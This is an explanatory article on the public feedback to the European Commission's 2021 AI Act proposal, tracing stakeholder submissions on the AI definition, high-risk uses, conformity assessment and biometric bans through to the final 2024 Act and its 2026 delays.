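# Public feedback on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act

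## How the feedback period worked and who responded

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the only EU body that may propose such laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The draft then went to the two bodies that amend and adopt EU laws: the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments. Five days after publication, the Commission also opened the draft to public comment. It had received just over 300 submissions by the time comments closed on 6 August, from companies, associations, campaign groups, universities and a few private citizens. Anyone can read the submissions, but it is much harder to establish whether they affected the law that the EU adopted in 2024, partly because of the procedure itself.

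The proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers by risk. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities, certain kinds of manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Most of the text dealt with the next tier, high-risk systems. These were lawful, but the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) had to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider also had to pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system met those requirements, which in some cases an outside body would carry out. A system could count as high-risk either because it was a product, or a safety part of a product, that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device, or because its use was listed in Annex III, which included hiring, education,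 policing and migration control. The third tier carried only transparency duties, so that people would know when they were talking to a machine or watching a deepfake video. The proposal put no new obligations on all other systems but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

### A comment box instead of a questionnaire

In the Commission's terms, the 2021 exercise was "feedback", although many people call it a "consultation". The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), a manual for Commission staff, distinguishes the two. In a consultation, the Commission asks specific questions and actively seeks evidence. Feedback lets people give general views on a document without answering set questions.

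Respondents registered on "Have Your Say", the Commission's website for public comment, and then typed into a comment box or uploaded a document. *EU Commission Invites Stakeholders Feedback on Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a client notice from the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out that the box allowed only limited feedback, so anyone with a lot to say attached a paper. The Commission put the responses online. It also undertook to present a summary of them to Parliament and Council, according to *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a notice the law firm Cooley published the day after the page opened.

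People who submitted feedback could not count on a reply. Under the toolbox, a manual for Commission staff, the Commission does not have to respond specifically to individual contributions to a call for evidence, the stage before it has a proposal. Staff must, however, write a report at that stage explaining how far they took people's views into account. After the proposal, the power to change the text passes to members of Parliament and ministers, who are not bound by the toolbox. They receive a summary of the feedback and need not tell anyone what they did with it.

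The European Public Health Alliance (EPHA, 2025) notes that civil society groups use this route less than the formal consultations, but counts the free-text format as an advantage because respondents can raise whatever they like. The format also makes the responses harder to tally.

The deadline for feedback changed several times. Cooley's notice of 27 April 2021 gave 22 June, about eight weeks after the opening. In May, recent-ecl (2021), a blog on European consumer law, gave 28 June. CEPIS's *Have your say* (2021), an announcement by a federation of computing societies, gave 30 June, and Sidley Austin revised its notice to say 15 July. The page stayed open until 6 August, more than fourteen weeks after the feedback period began.

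Translation is the most likely reason the deadline kept moving. The Commission allows eight weeks for feedback on a proposal, but the eight weeks start only once the proposal is available in every official EU language, and the Commission keeps extending the closing date in the meantime. VATupdate (2023), a tax news site, described this rule when the Commission opened a package of VAT proposals for comment, and MLex's *Stakeholders invited to comment on EU cybersecurity law revision* (2026) reported the same rolling extension for a cybersecurity law. If the rule worked that way in 2021, the last translation of the AI proposal arrived around 11 June. This is an inference from later cases, but it fits the small steps in which the Commission extended the deadline. It also fits a discrepancy in *Analisi di influenza politica tramite tecniche di analisi testuale* (Magrini, 2025), a University of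 Bologna thesis, which describes the window as eight weeks long but dates it from 26 April to 6 August.

### The larger consultation of 2020

Before proposing the Act, the Commission consulted the public on its White Paper on AI, a policy document that set out options for a future law. This consultation ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020 and, unlike the 2021 feedback period, used a questionnaire. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, count 1,216 contributions, about four times as many as in 2021. A shorter round on the Commission's outline of its plans followed from 23 July to 10 September 2020, according to Magrini.

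Respondents to the questionnaire scored items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the scores of 505 organisations, after excluding 460 responses that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. The mean score was 4.3 for concern about harms such as discrimination and unexplainable decisions, and 4.5 for the importance of mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. Businesses were the least concerned, with a predicted score of 3.92 against 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for NGOs, and they also leaned towards laxer rules. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

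In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden, Lake (2026) grouped submissions to the 2020 consultation by the beliefs they expressed and found clusters that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. This is compatible with the previous finding, because types of organisation can differ on average while their views overlap a good deal.

The 2020 scores do not show how respondents viewed the AI Act, since nobody answering the questionnaire had seen a draft. A respondent could rate "human oversight" 5 out of 5 and then object to the article that requires it. In 2021, respondents commented on actual clauses, and many proposed new wording, but they gave no scores. Tallberg and colleagues chose the 2020 round partly because it had scores, and partly because the later rounds drew fewer submissions and dealt with narrower questions.

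### Who wrote in

Kirk, Righini and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, reported 304 pieces of feedback when the period closed. Năstasă, Maer Matei and Mocanu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest account of who responded. They counted 303 valid responses and kept 262 after removing duplicates, empty entries and everything not in English.

| Type of respondent | Documents | Share |
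|---|---|---|
| Companies and other businesses | 81 | 31.0% |
| Business associations | 65 | 24.9% |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 51 | 19.5% |
| Universities and research institutes | 19 | 7.3% |
| Other | 19 | 7.3% |
| Trade unions | 11 | 4.2% |
| Citizens of the EU | 8 | 3.1% |
| Public authorities | 4 | 1.5% |
| Consumer groups | 3 | 1.1% |

The rows add up to 261, one short of the stated total, but the difference is immaterial. Companies and business associations sent 146 documents, or 56 per cent. Business made up about 40 per cent of the 2020 sample, but that sample excludes citizens and organisations from outside the EU, so the two shares are not directly comparable. Very few private individuals responded in 2021. Most respondents were organisations with a position to defend and paid staff to write their submissions. Four years later, by contrast, 94 per cent of the 4,325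 responses to a Commission call for evidence on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, were short texts typed into the web form, according to *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026).

Belgium accounted for 31 per cent of the English documents, Germany for 16, the United States for 10, and the United Kingdom and France for 7 each. Belgium's lead is weak evidence of Belgian opinion, because many European associations and foreign companies keep an office in Brussels to be near the EU institutions. Tallberg and colleagues give the same explanation for the Belgian surplus in 2020. Counting only English documents probably raises the share from Brussels-based groups further, because groups that lobby there routinely write in English, while a regional trade union may not.

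The table is also not a tally of votes, because one association may represent thousands of firms, and a large company can submit its own feedback while also belonging to two or three associations that submit theirs.

### What the text-mining studies measured

Because reading some 300 position papers closely takes a long time, several researchers have used software for a first pass. Năstasă and colleagues used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, the standard topic model. Topic models are statistical methods for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents.

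The model starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The researchers first cut the vocabulary to 1,044 words by removing stop words (small grammatical words), words that occur in only a few documents, and words that do little to distinguish one document from another. To identify this last group, they gave word *i* in document *j* the weight *f* × log(*D* / (1 + *d*)), where *f* is how often the word occurs in that document, *D* is the number of documents and *d* is the number of documents that contain the word. The weight is high for a word that one respondent uses constantly and the others rarely use, and close to zero for a word that everybody uses.

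The model then treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It assumes that each word was produced by picking a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. The algorithm uses the words in each document to estimate the mixture most likely to have produced them. The researchers settled on twelve topics, guided by two statistical criteria and their own judgment of which groupings they could interpret. The algorithm does not label the topics, so the researchers named them after looking at the most probable words in each.

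Three topics dominated: the application of AI in industry, transparency and responsibility, and the testing of AI systems. These mainly reflect companies and business associations, because they sent most of the documents. Four more topics, labelled consumer education, law enforcement, fundamental rights and ethical concerns, varied with the type of respondent. Academic institutions were more likely to discuss the last three. NGOs leaned towards law enforcement and ethical concerns, a topic whose leading words include "biometric", "recognition" and "surveillance". The remaining five topics were finance and banking, health management, medical devices, the safety of personal data, and research and innovation.

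The paper links consumer education to trade unions in its results section but to consumer organisations in its conclusion. There is little evidence for either claim, with only eleven documents from the unions and three from the consumer groups. The "law enforcement" label is also ambiguous. In debates about the AI Act the phrase usually means the police, but the researchers interpret the topic as applying the law to protect citizens. The topic's word list, which includes words like "right", "legal", "protection" and "enforcement", fits both meanings.

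The more basic limit is that the model does not use word order. "Ban facial recognition, do not regulate it" and "Regulate facial recognition, do not ban it" contain the same words, so a topic model cannot distinguish them. The method can show that NGOs wrote more about biometrics than companies did, but not what either group wanted done about biometrics. When Năstasă and colleagues suggest a motive, such as companies fearing for their trade secrets, this is a reasonable guess, which they word as a guess.

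Measuring tone gets only a little closer to measuring opinion. In the conference abstract *Public opinion on EU regulations on artificial intelligence*, Batzdorfer applied sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text's language is, to all three rounds from 2020 and 2021. Research organisations mostly took a negative stance towards AI and focused on discrimination and misuse. That doesn't mean they opposed the AI Act, and if anything one would expect respondents with more negative views of AI to want more regulation.

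In *Mining EU consultations through AI*, Di Porto, Fantozzi and colleagues (2024) examined whether respondents whom the Commission puts in the same group resemble each other. They compared 830 responses to three legislative proposals, the AI Act and two laws on online platforms, first by shared vocabulary and then by meaning, using a language model that could match texts making the same point in different words. Small and medium companies, which the Commission treats as one opinion group, showed low similarity on all three proposals by both methods. In earlier work on the two platform laws, described in The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders* (2022), software that grouped respondents by their language likewise put small organisations in one cluster and medium and large ones in another.

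This matters for the summary that the Commission promised to Parliament and Council. If officials report what "small and medium enterprises" think when they have no common view, a position that only some of them hold can pass for the majority view. The study does not show that this happened with the AI Act, but it does show that the standard categories, including those in the table above, are weaker evidence of shared opinion than they appear. A similarity score also does not show what each respondent wanted. Bertaglia and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods because they cannot point to the passage in a submission that supports a given position. Their own system attaches a verbatim quotation to every topic it finds, but they built it for the Digital Fairness Act responses, so finding out what respondents wanted from the AI Act still requires reading their submissions.

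### Where the governments spoke

Only four of the English documents came from public authorities. One was a paper of 28 July from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2021). The UK had by then left the EU and had no vote on the law. EU member governments had little reason to use a public comment page, because they could change the text themselves in the Council.

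National governments commented through the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a committee of national officials that reviews draft laws before ministers see them. It set a deadline of 26 October 2021 for written comments on Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes, which contain the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk rules. The main collection, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), contains comments from 17 governments, including those of France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. A supplement of 18 November, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), adds comments from Hungary and Ireland and further remarks from France. Neither document includes comments from Germany, though it may still have submitted some.

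Governments commented on the proposal separately from the public, using a form from the Council of the EU. The form had the Commission's text in one column, a second column for new wording and a third for explanations, so governments were in effect editing the law line by line. Their comments were not public at first, and the papers were marked "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation. The main table of comments became partly accessible to the public in January 2022, and the civil liberties group Statewatch published Council papers containing Portugal's comments.

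Some governments also gathered opinions at home. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment ran a *Call for views in response to the European Commission proposal*, with a deadline of 23 July 2021, two weeks before the Commission's page closed. Irish companies and charities could therefore also submit views for the negotiations through their own government, and those responses do not appear on "Have Your Say".

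According to the Irish notice, the Commission was aiming for 12 to 18 months of negotiation, but the process took over three years. The Council agreed its negotiating position, known as the general approach, in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two then entered trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text. They reached a political deal on 9 December 2023, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act* records. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and, according to the Council of the EU, entered into force on 1 August that year.

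The Council adopted its position sixteen months after the last public comment, and Parliament adopted its own nearly two years after that comment. Lobbyists kept meeting officials throughout, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a clause that matches a request from the summer of 2021 may have been added because of something that happened much later. The text has also changed since adoption. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* lists a further regulation, approved on 29 June 2026, that postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

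## The definition of AI and the high-risk category

Under the proposal, a company would have to work out whether its product contained an "AI system" and, if so, whether that system was high-risk. Article 3(1) defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Annex I had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, together with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The Commission could update the list by delegated act, a fast procedure for changing non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but cannot amend it.

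Article 6 made AI systems high-risk in two ways, through EU product safety law and through Annex III. AI in a regulated product was high-risk only if the safety law also required an outside body to check that product. But every system with a use listed under one of Annex III's eight areas was high-risk, even if it contributed very little to the decision it was used for.

### A definition that caught ordinary software

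The statistical group drew the most complaints. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that techUK, the British industry body, thought the definition covered statistical software and even general computer programs. IBM and Huawei also asked for a narrower definition. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national AI associations, warned that almost any software could qualify. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, made the more careful complaint that even if a program met the definition but had no listed use, and so faced few duties or none, its maker would still have to check whether the law applied.

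Respondents proposed different remedies. CIPL (2021), a think tank funded by a law firm and 80 member companies, wanted the definition to cover only systems that learn by themselves and adapt over time, and to exclude processes that humans define. This would exempt an expert system built from hand-written rules, even one that decides who receives a benefit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission’s Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) asked only for "autonomy" to be part of the definition.

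Small Business Standards' *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021), from an association that represents small firms in standard-setting, questioned whether the law should list techniques at all. Lenders have scored borrowers with statistics for decades, and a linear model can do the same job as a random forest, a machine-learning method. The association concluded that the law should be based on the application rather than the algorithm. This is a good argument against Annex I, but it doesn't support a narrower law. If the borrower gets the same refusal either way, there is as much reason to regulate the old model as to exempt the new one. The European AI Forum wanted the definition to cover only "real AI applications", but it also wanted the rules to cover any other technology with an equivalent effect, so that nobody could escape them by switching technique.

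EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), from a network of 45 digital rights groups, welcomed the broad definition because it brought many potentially harmful systems into scope. Academics were divided. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, writing from Cambridge and Valencia, welcomed the breadth because it would help the law keep up with the technology. In *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament*, Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues, writing for the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava, thought the definition would catch many systems that did not belong in it, and singled out the group of statistical techniques. But they wanted it to cover software that contains a listed technique, as well as software developed with one.

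Governments raised the same issue that autumn. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 3 November 2021, Denmark objected that the text covered common statistical systems and proposed new wording, under which an AI system "operates with a level of autonomy". It also wanted a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) to say that software that only automates codified rules is not AI. In the Council's main collection of government comments, the Netherlands worried that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and loosely defined high-risk areas might together lead to the regulation of algorithms that posed minimal risk.

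| Version | What counts as an AI system | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives | Three groups in Annex I, including statistics |
| Council, December 2022 | A system with elements of autonomy that infers how to reach its objectives | Machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based approaches; no annex |
| Parliament, June 2023 | A machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that generates outputs | No list |
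| Final Act, 2024 | A machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs | No list in the article |

Both of Denmark's requests have a counterpart in the final Act. Article 3(1) includes autonomy in the definition of AI, and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. But this is weak evidence of Danish influence. The U.S. Chamber had asked for autonomy three months earlier, and Denmark pointed to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The final text follows that definition closely, so a shared source would explain the match just as well. The final Act did not adopt CIPL's stricter test. It says a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that stops learning before it is sold can still count as AI.

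### Which uses belong on the list

Industry respondents mostly liked having a list of high-risk uses but wanted narrower entries. DIGITALEUROPE feared that the critical infrastructure heading might cover AI tools for office management, but this was a poor example because the entry under that heading covered only safety components. CIPL made a stronger case about "task allocation" at work, which the proposal listed without qualification. The final Act covers task allocation only where it is based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits.

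Other requests would have changed the test for high-risk status. According to Tech Monitor, techUK wanted the status only for systems with a high probability of harming a user. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to limit it to AI that makes explicit recommendations or decisions, leaving out "support systems". In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Denmark proposed a threshold of significant risk of serious harm that would be difficult to reverse.

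Clarke and colleagues saw the opposite danger, that companies might avoid the rules by presenting AI as marginal to their decisions when it was in fact very important. For example, a company could use a system to generate an insight, destroy the model, and have its staff apply the insight. The researchers conceded that it might be very hard to establish how far AI had been involved.

The Council's general approach exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Parliament would have required a significant risk of harm, and a provider who thought its system fell short would have had to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

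- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption resembles what the U.S. Chamber asked for but is narrower. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, supports a human decision but will usually remain high-risk because it also profiles the applicants. The provider decides whether the exemption applies without needing an authority's prior approval, but must document its reasoning and register the system. This leaves the final Act exposed to the behaviour that Clarke and colleagues described, with the documentation and registration requirements as the main safeguard.

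Those who wanted a longer high-risk list got little of what they asked for. Mesarčík and colleagues proposed adding environmental protection, transport beyond critical infrastructure, and the "attention economy", meaning social media systems that profit from spreading disinformation. None became an area in Annex III. Parliament voted to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, which comes close to the attention economy proposal, but the negotiators dropped the entry in trilogue.

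The most distinctive match between the feedback and the final Act concerns schools. In the Council of the EU's collection, the Netherlands pointed out that the word "students" might be read as excluding primary and secondary pupils. It suggested covering institutions "at all levels" and adding systems used for "steering the learning process". The final Act refers to institutions at all levels and to learning outcomes used to steer the learning process. Dozens of respondents could independently complain that a definition was too broad, but far fewer would use these phrases, so they are the best evidence of influence in the dispute over the list. They came from a government with a seat in the negotiations, though another delegation may have suggested them too.

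### Who checks the system, and at what cost

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, identified two main enforcement mechanisms in the proposal: the conformity assessment and a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use. For most Annex III uses, the provider would carry out the assessment itself. CIPL and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported this, arguing that requiring prior approval for every high-risk system would harm innovation. Both quoted the Commission's remark that expertise in auditing AI "is only now being accumulated". EDRi objected that providers have a financial interest in passing their own systems and lack the expertise to judge effects on people's rights. In its position paper *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), the European consumer organisation BEUC called for outside assessment to be the rule.

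A shortage of auditors is a better reason to phase in outside checks than to never require them. The final Act still kept self-assessment for every area of Annex III except biometrics. Even for biometrics, a provider that follows harmonised standards may assess its own system, an option EDRi had asked legislators to remove.

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes them has considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance told Tech Monitor that small firms rarely have time for technical committees, and suggested paying them to take part. Slovakia, in the Council of the EU's collection, objected to leaving fundamental rights to technical standards made by private entities. Clarke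 and colleagues had a similar worry about common specifications, the Commission's alternative to standards. They imagined a company that knows its digital health adviser is less accurate for one group of people and lobbies for a measure of fairness that hides the problem.

Small Business Standards, an association for small firms, also doubted the official estimate of €5,000 to €7,000 for conformity assessment and certification. It argued that this covered only the audit, and that the full cost, including consultants and staff time, would be several times higher. The association may be right about preparation, which takes work whoever does the checking, but most providers of Annex III systems would not have needed an outside auditor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a much larger figure, up to €400,000, from a study sponsored by the Commission, but that was the cost of setting up a quality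 management system, not of conformity assessment and certification.

A third figure, 17 per cent, appears in both submissions with different meanings. The Chamber said the Act would consume up to 17 per cent of AI investment in Europe, whereas Small Business Standards took the figure as the share of the AI investment budget that the Commission meant to spend on validation and regulation. The Chamber's claim is hard to reconcile with the proposal, which placed nearly all its costs on high-risk systems. Those costs could reach 17 per cent of all AI investment only if most AI were high-risk or the cost per system were enormous.

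Industry had a stronger case on data, and more success. Article 10(3) required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". CIPL explained that nobody could comply, because even expert human labellers disagree and there is always more data to collect, with some loss of privacy. DIGITALEUROPE added that developers sometimes train a system on flawed data deliberately, so that it can handle similar data in use. CIPL suggested a best-efforts standard instead. The Council's 2022 text required error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible", and the final Act kept that phrase. None of the NGO or academic submissions discussed here defended the original wording.

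DIGITALEUROPE and EDRi both argued that a provider cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its system, but they disagreed about how to divide duties between provider and user. DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be free to shift duties by contract to whoever could best carry them out. EDRi wanted the provider to keep its duties and the user to take on new ones, above all a human rights impact assessment before putting any high-risk system into use. The user would have to consult the people affected, publish the result, and abandon the system if it could not adequately reduce the harms.

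The Council's general approach did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament's position required one from nearly all users of high-risk systems and barred them from going ahead without a workable plan to reduce the risks. Article 27 of the final Act drops that ban and requires the assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must send the results to an authority. Public bodies must also put a summary in the EU database, though the entries for policing and migration are not public. EDRi therefore got the assessment it had asked for, but in a weaker form that covers fewer users.

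### One submission followed to the final Act

Clarke and colleagues named the clauses they wanted changed, so their submission is easy to check against the law. Under Article 7(1) of the proposal, the Commission could add a use to Annex III if the use met two conditions. Point (a) required the use to fall within one of the eight existing areas. Point (b) required a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

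The researchers wanted point (a) deleted. Their example was a digital assistant that gives financial, legal or medical advice, which could do serious damage but did not seem to fit any of the eight areas. Mesarčík and colleagues saw the same gap and warned that the Commission might force new uses into areas where they did not belong, because adding a new area would take years of ordinary lawmaking.

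The request faced a legal obstacle because the EU treaties allow delegated acts only for non-essential parts of a law. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether even adding uses within the existing areas would qualify. Adding whole areas would be even harder to defend. Parliament still deleted point (a) in 2023 and gave the Commission power over "areas or use-cases", but the request failed in the trilogue, and the final Act restored the condition.

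The second request was to count harm to society. An assistant that favours certain products or ideologies could distort markets and elections without detectably harming any one user. The researchers suggested reading Article 7(2)(d), on the extent of harm, to include this. Parliament went further and added the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the harms that could justify a new entry. The final Article 7 went back to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its criterion on extent now mentions disproportionate effects on a particular group, which meets the request in small part. Under another new criterion, the Commission must weigh a system's benefits for "society at large", but there is no equivalent for harms.

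Third, the researchers asked for fixed dates for reviewing the annexes. The proposal already provided for a yearly review of Annex III, which CIPL disliked because annual changes would leave companies uncertain. Article 112 of the final Act keeps the yearly review and extends it to the list of banned practices. It also requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas. That largely meets the request, but if new areas are needed, the Commission can only propose a new law to add them.

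The researchers also wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives, to be able to propose changes to the annexes. Article 66 of the final Act lets the Board give opinions on its own initiative, including on delegated acts, but the Commission can ignore them. The researchers noticed, too, that the proposal gave the Commission no power to update Annex VIII, which sets out what goes into the public database of high-risk systems. They thought this was an oversight and drafted a clause to fix it, but the final Act does not give the Commission that power either.

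Denmark had more success with its request on Article 7. It had complained that a high-risk list open only to additions would grow forever, and Article 7(3) of the final Act allows the Commission to remove entries as well.

### The high-risk rules in late 2026

Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, with the harmonised standards running late, the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The regulation approved in June 2026 instead sets fixed dates that delay the rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. People subject to Annex III systems must also wait sixteen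 months longer for the fundamental rights impact assessment.

DIGITALEUROPE asked for a longer transition in its 2021 submission, arguing that several requirements would be extremely difficult to turn into standards. In February 2026 it published a paper on the omnibus whose title includes the words "a necessary pause". Its forecast about standards was sound, though the 2021 request is very unlikely to have caused a decision taken five years later.

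The exemption in Article 6(3) also needs clarifying, because a provider can have dozens of duties or almost none depending on how a phrase like "narrow procedural task" is interpreted. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and opened draft guidelines on Article 6 to public comment later that year, which gave companies and campaign groups another chance to argue over what counts as high-risk.

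## Banned practices and biometric identification

A company could sell a high-risk system once it had met the requirements. Article 5 of the proposal dealt with practices that no amount of testing or documentation would make lawful, and it listed four:

- using subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
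- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, again with likely physical or psychological harm;
- social scoring by public authorities, meaning ratings of people's trustworthiness over time that lead to disproportionate treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. It is "real-time" when done on a live camera feed and "post" when done on recordings.

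The ban on live identification had three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They could also use it to look for suspects in any offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, if it carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases. In slides for an expert group, the European Commission interpreted the exceptions fairly broadly. A threat to life, for example, could include a vulnerable missing person who urgently needed medication. According to the slides, two experts also had to confirm each match.

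### What the bans left out

Under the proposal, police could still run biometric identification software on recorded footage. Private companies and other public authorities could use it live, subject to data protection law. CDT Europe (2023), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the ban also did not cover private places such as homes and offices.

The bans on manipulation applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that this condition left individuals to prove the harm, and that many systems target groups rather than specific people. *AIA in-depth #2*, by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, concluded that the bans would cover only a rare and narrow set of practices.

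The ban also did not cover social scoring by companies. EDRi doubted that the ban would cover even SyRI, a Dutch government system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, because the proposal seemed to be aimed at a single score used for many purposes.

### The data protection authorities

The most influential criticism of Article 5 came in the EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) rather than through the website. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The Commission formally requested their opinion on 22 April 2021, the day after publishing the proposal, as EU law provides. The opinion is dated 18 June, in the middle of the feedback period.

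The two bodies thought the conditions in Article 5 might make the bans "meaningless in practice". They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait, voice and keystrokes, in publicly accessible places, by anyone and for any purpose. They also wanted to ban all social scoring, police predictions of whether a person will offend, and the use of biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. They wanted emotion recognition to be illegal except for well-specified health or research uses.

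The data protection authorities argued that live identification was disproportionate because the software has to process the faces of everyone passing through a railway station to find a few people. They also argued that the police will nearly always be looking for enough suspects to justify leaving the system on. They saw little difference between identifying people from live and recorded footage, since people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them from the video afterwards.

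EDRi and Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), both of which did go through the feedback process, relied heavily on this opinion and copied its wording for the general ban almost exactly. It is therefore very hard to credit any one of the three for a later change that they had all requested.

### Why EDRi did not trust safeguards

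EDRi wanted the ban on remote biometric identification to cover every purpose, recordings as well as live video, and online spaces as well as streets. It also wanted to restrict the sale of the equipment. It asked for further bans on:

- predicting crime, whether from a person's traits or from a location;
- uses in migration control that undermine the right to asylum, including AI that assesses asylum claims or forecasts people's movements in order to stop them arriving;
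- emotion recognition;
- sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation;
- invasive monitoring and algorithmic management at work and in education;
- any other AI use that amounts to mass surveillance.

EDRi argued that prior approval would not protect people from live identification. Police could skip it in a "duly justified situation of urgency", a phrase each government could interpret for itself. The approving authority could rely on "clear indications" supplied by the force that wanted to use the system. The authority also had to consider the harm that might follow if the police did not use the system, which EDRi thought would make approval more likely. The proposal also banned only the use of these systems, so a city could buy the cameras, software and database, keep them running for permitted purposes, and then need only an authorisation to identify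 its residents live.

EDRi's argument about accuracy is less persuasive as a case for a ban. It referred to the base rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare the target is. Suppose software scans 100,000 passers-by, one of whom is a wanted man, and wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most one suspect, so each match has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right. This is a strong reason not to convict anyone on a match alone, and EDRi cited a Dutch court that had acquitted a defendant in such a case. But police can treat a match as a lead and check it. Improvements in the software also weaken this objection, while strengthening the objection that people lose their anonymity in public.

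The proposal classified many uses of AI in predictive policing and migration control as high-risk. EDRi argued that better data and documentation could not fix systems that learn from past policing. If police have patrolled a poor district heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and a model trained on those records will predict more crime there, which leads police to return. EDRi believed that classifying such a system as high-risk would declare it acceptable and leave the people it harmed to seek redress.

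### Access Now on emotion recognition

The proposal treated emotion recognition as high-risk only in policing and migration control. Elsewhere, users mostly only had to tell people about it. Access Now, an international digital rights group, could not see what telling people would achieve. If software marks an employee down for looking unhappy, knowing about the software does not help the employee. The group's submission mentioned Canon offices where cameras let only smiling workers into certain rooms.

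Access Now made two arguments for a complete ban on emotion recognition. First, it argued that the technology does not work. It cited a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that the science of emotion could not support commercial efforts to read feelings from faces, and a study in which such systems attributed more negative emotions to Black people. Second, it argued that these systems interfere with people's rights whether or not they work, because people will change how they behave if they think a machine is assessing their mood.

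The two arguments have different implications, because a working version should be legal if the only objection is that the technology fails. Access Now partly accepted this, saying that legislators could add exceptions if scientists ever proved that a system worked and did not undermine fundamental rights. But it rejected the health exception that the data protection authorities wanted, arguing that patients also need protection from pseudoscience.

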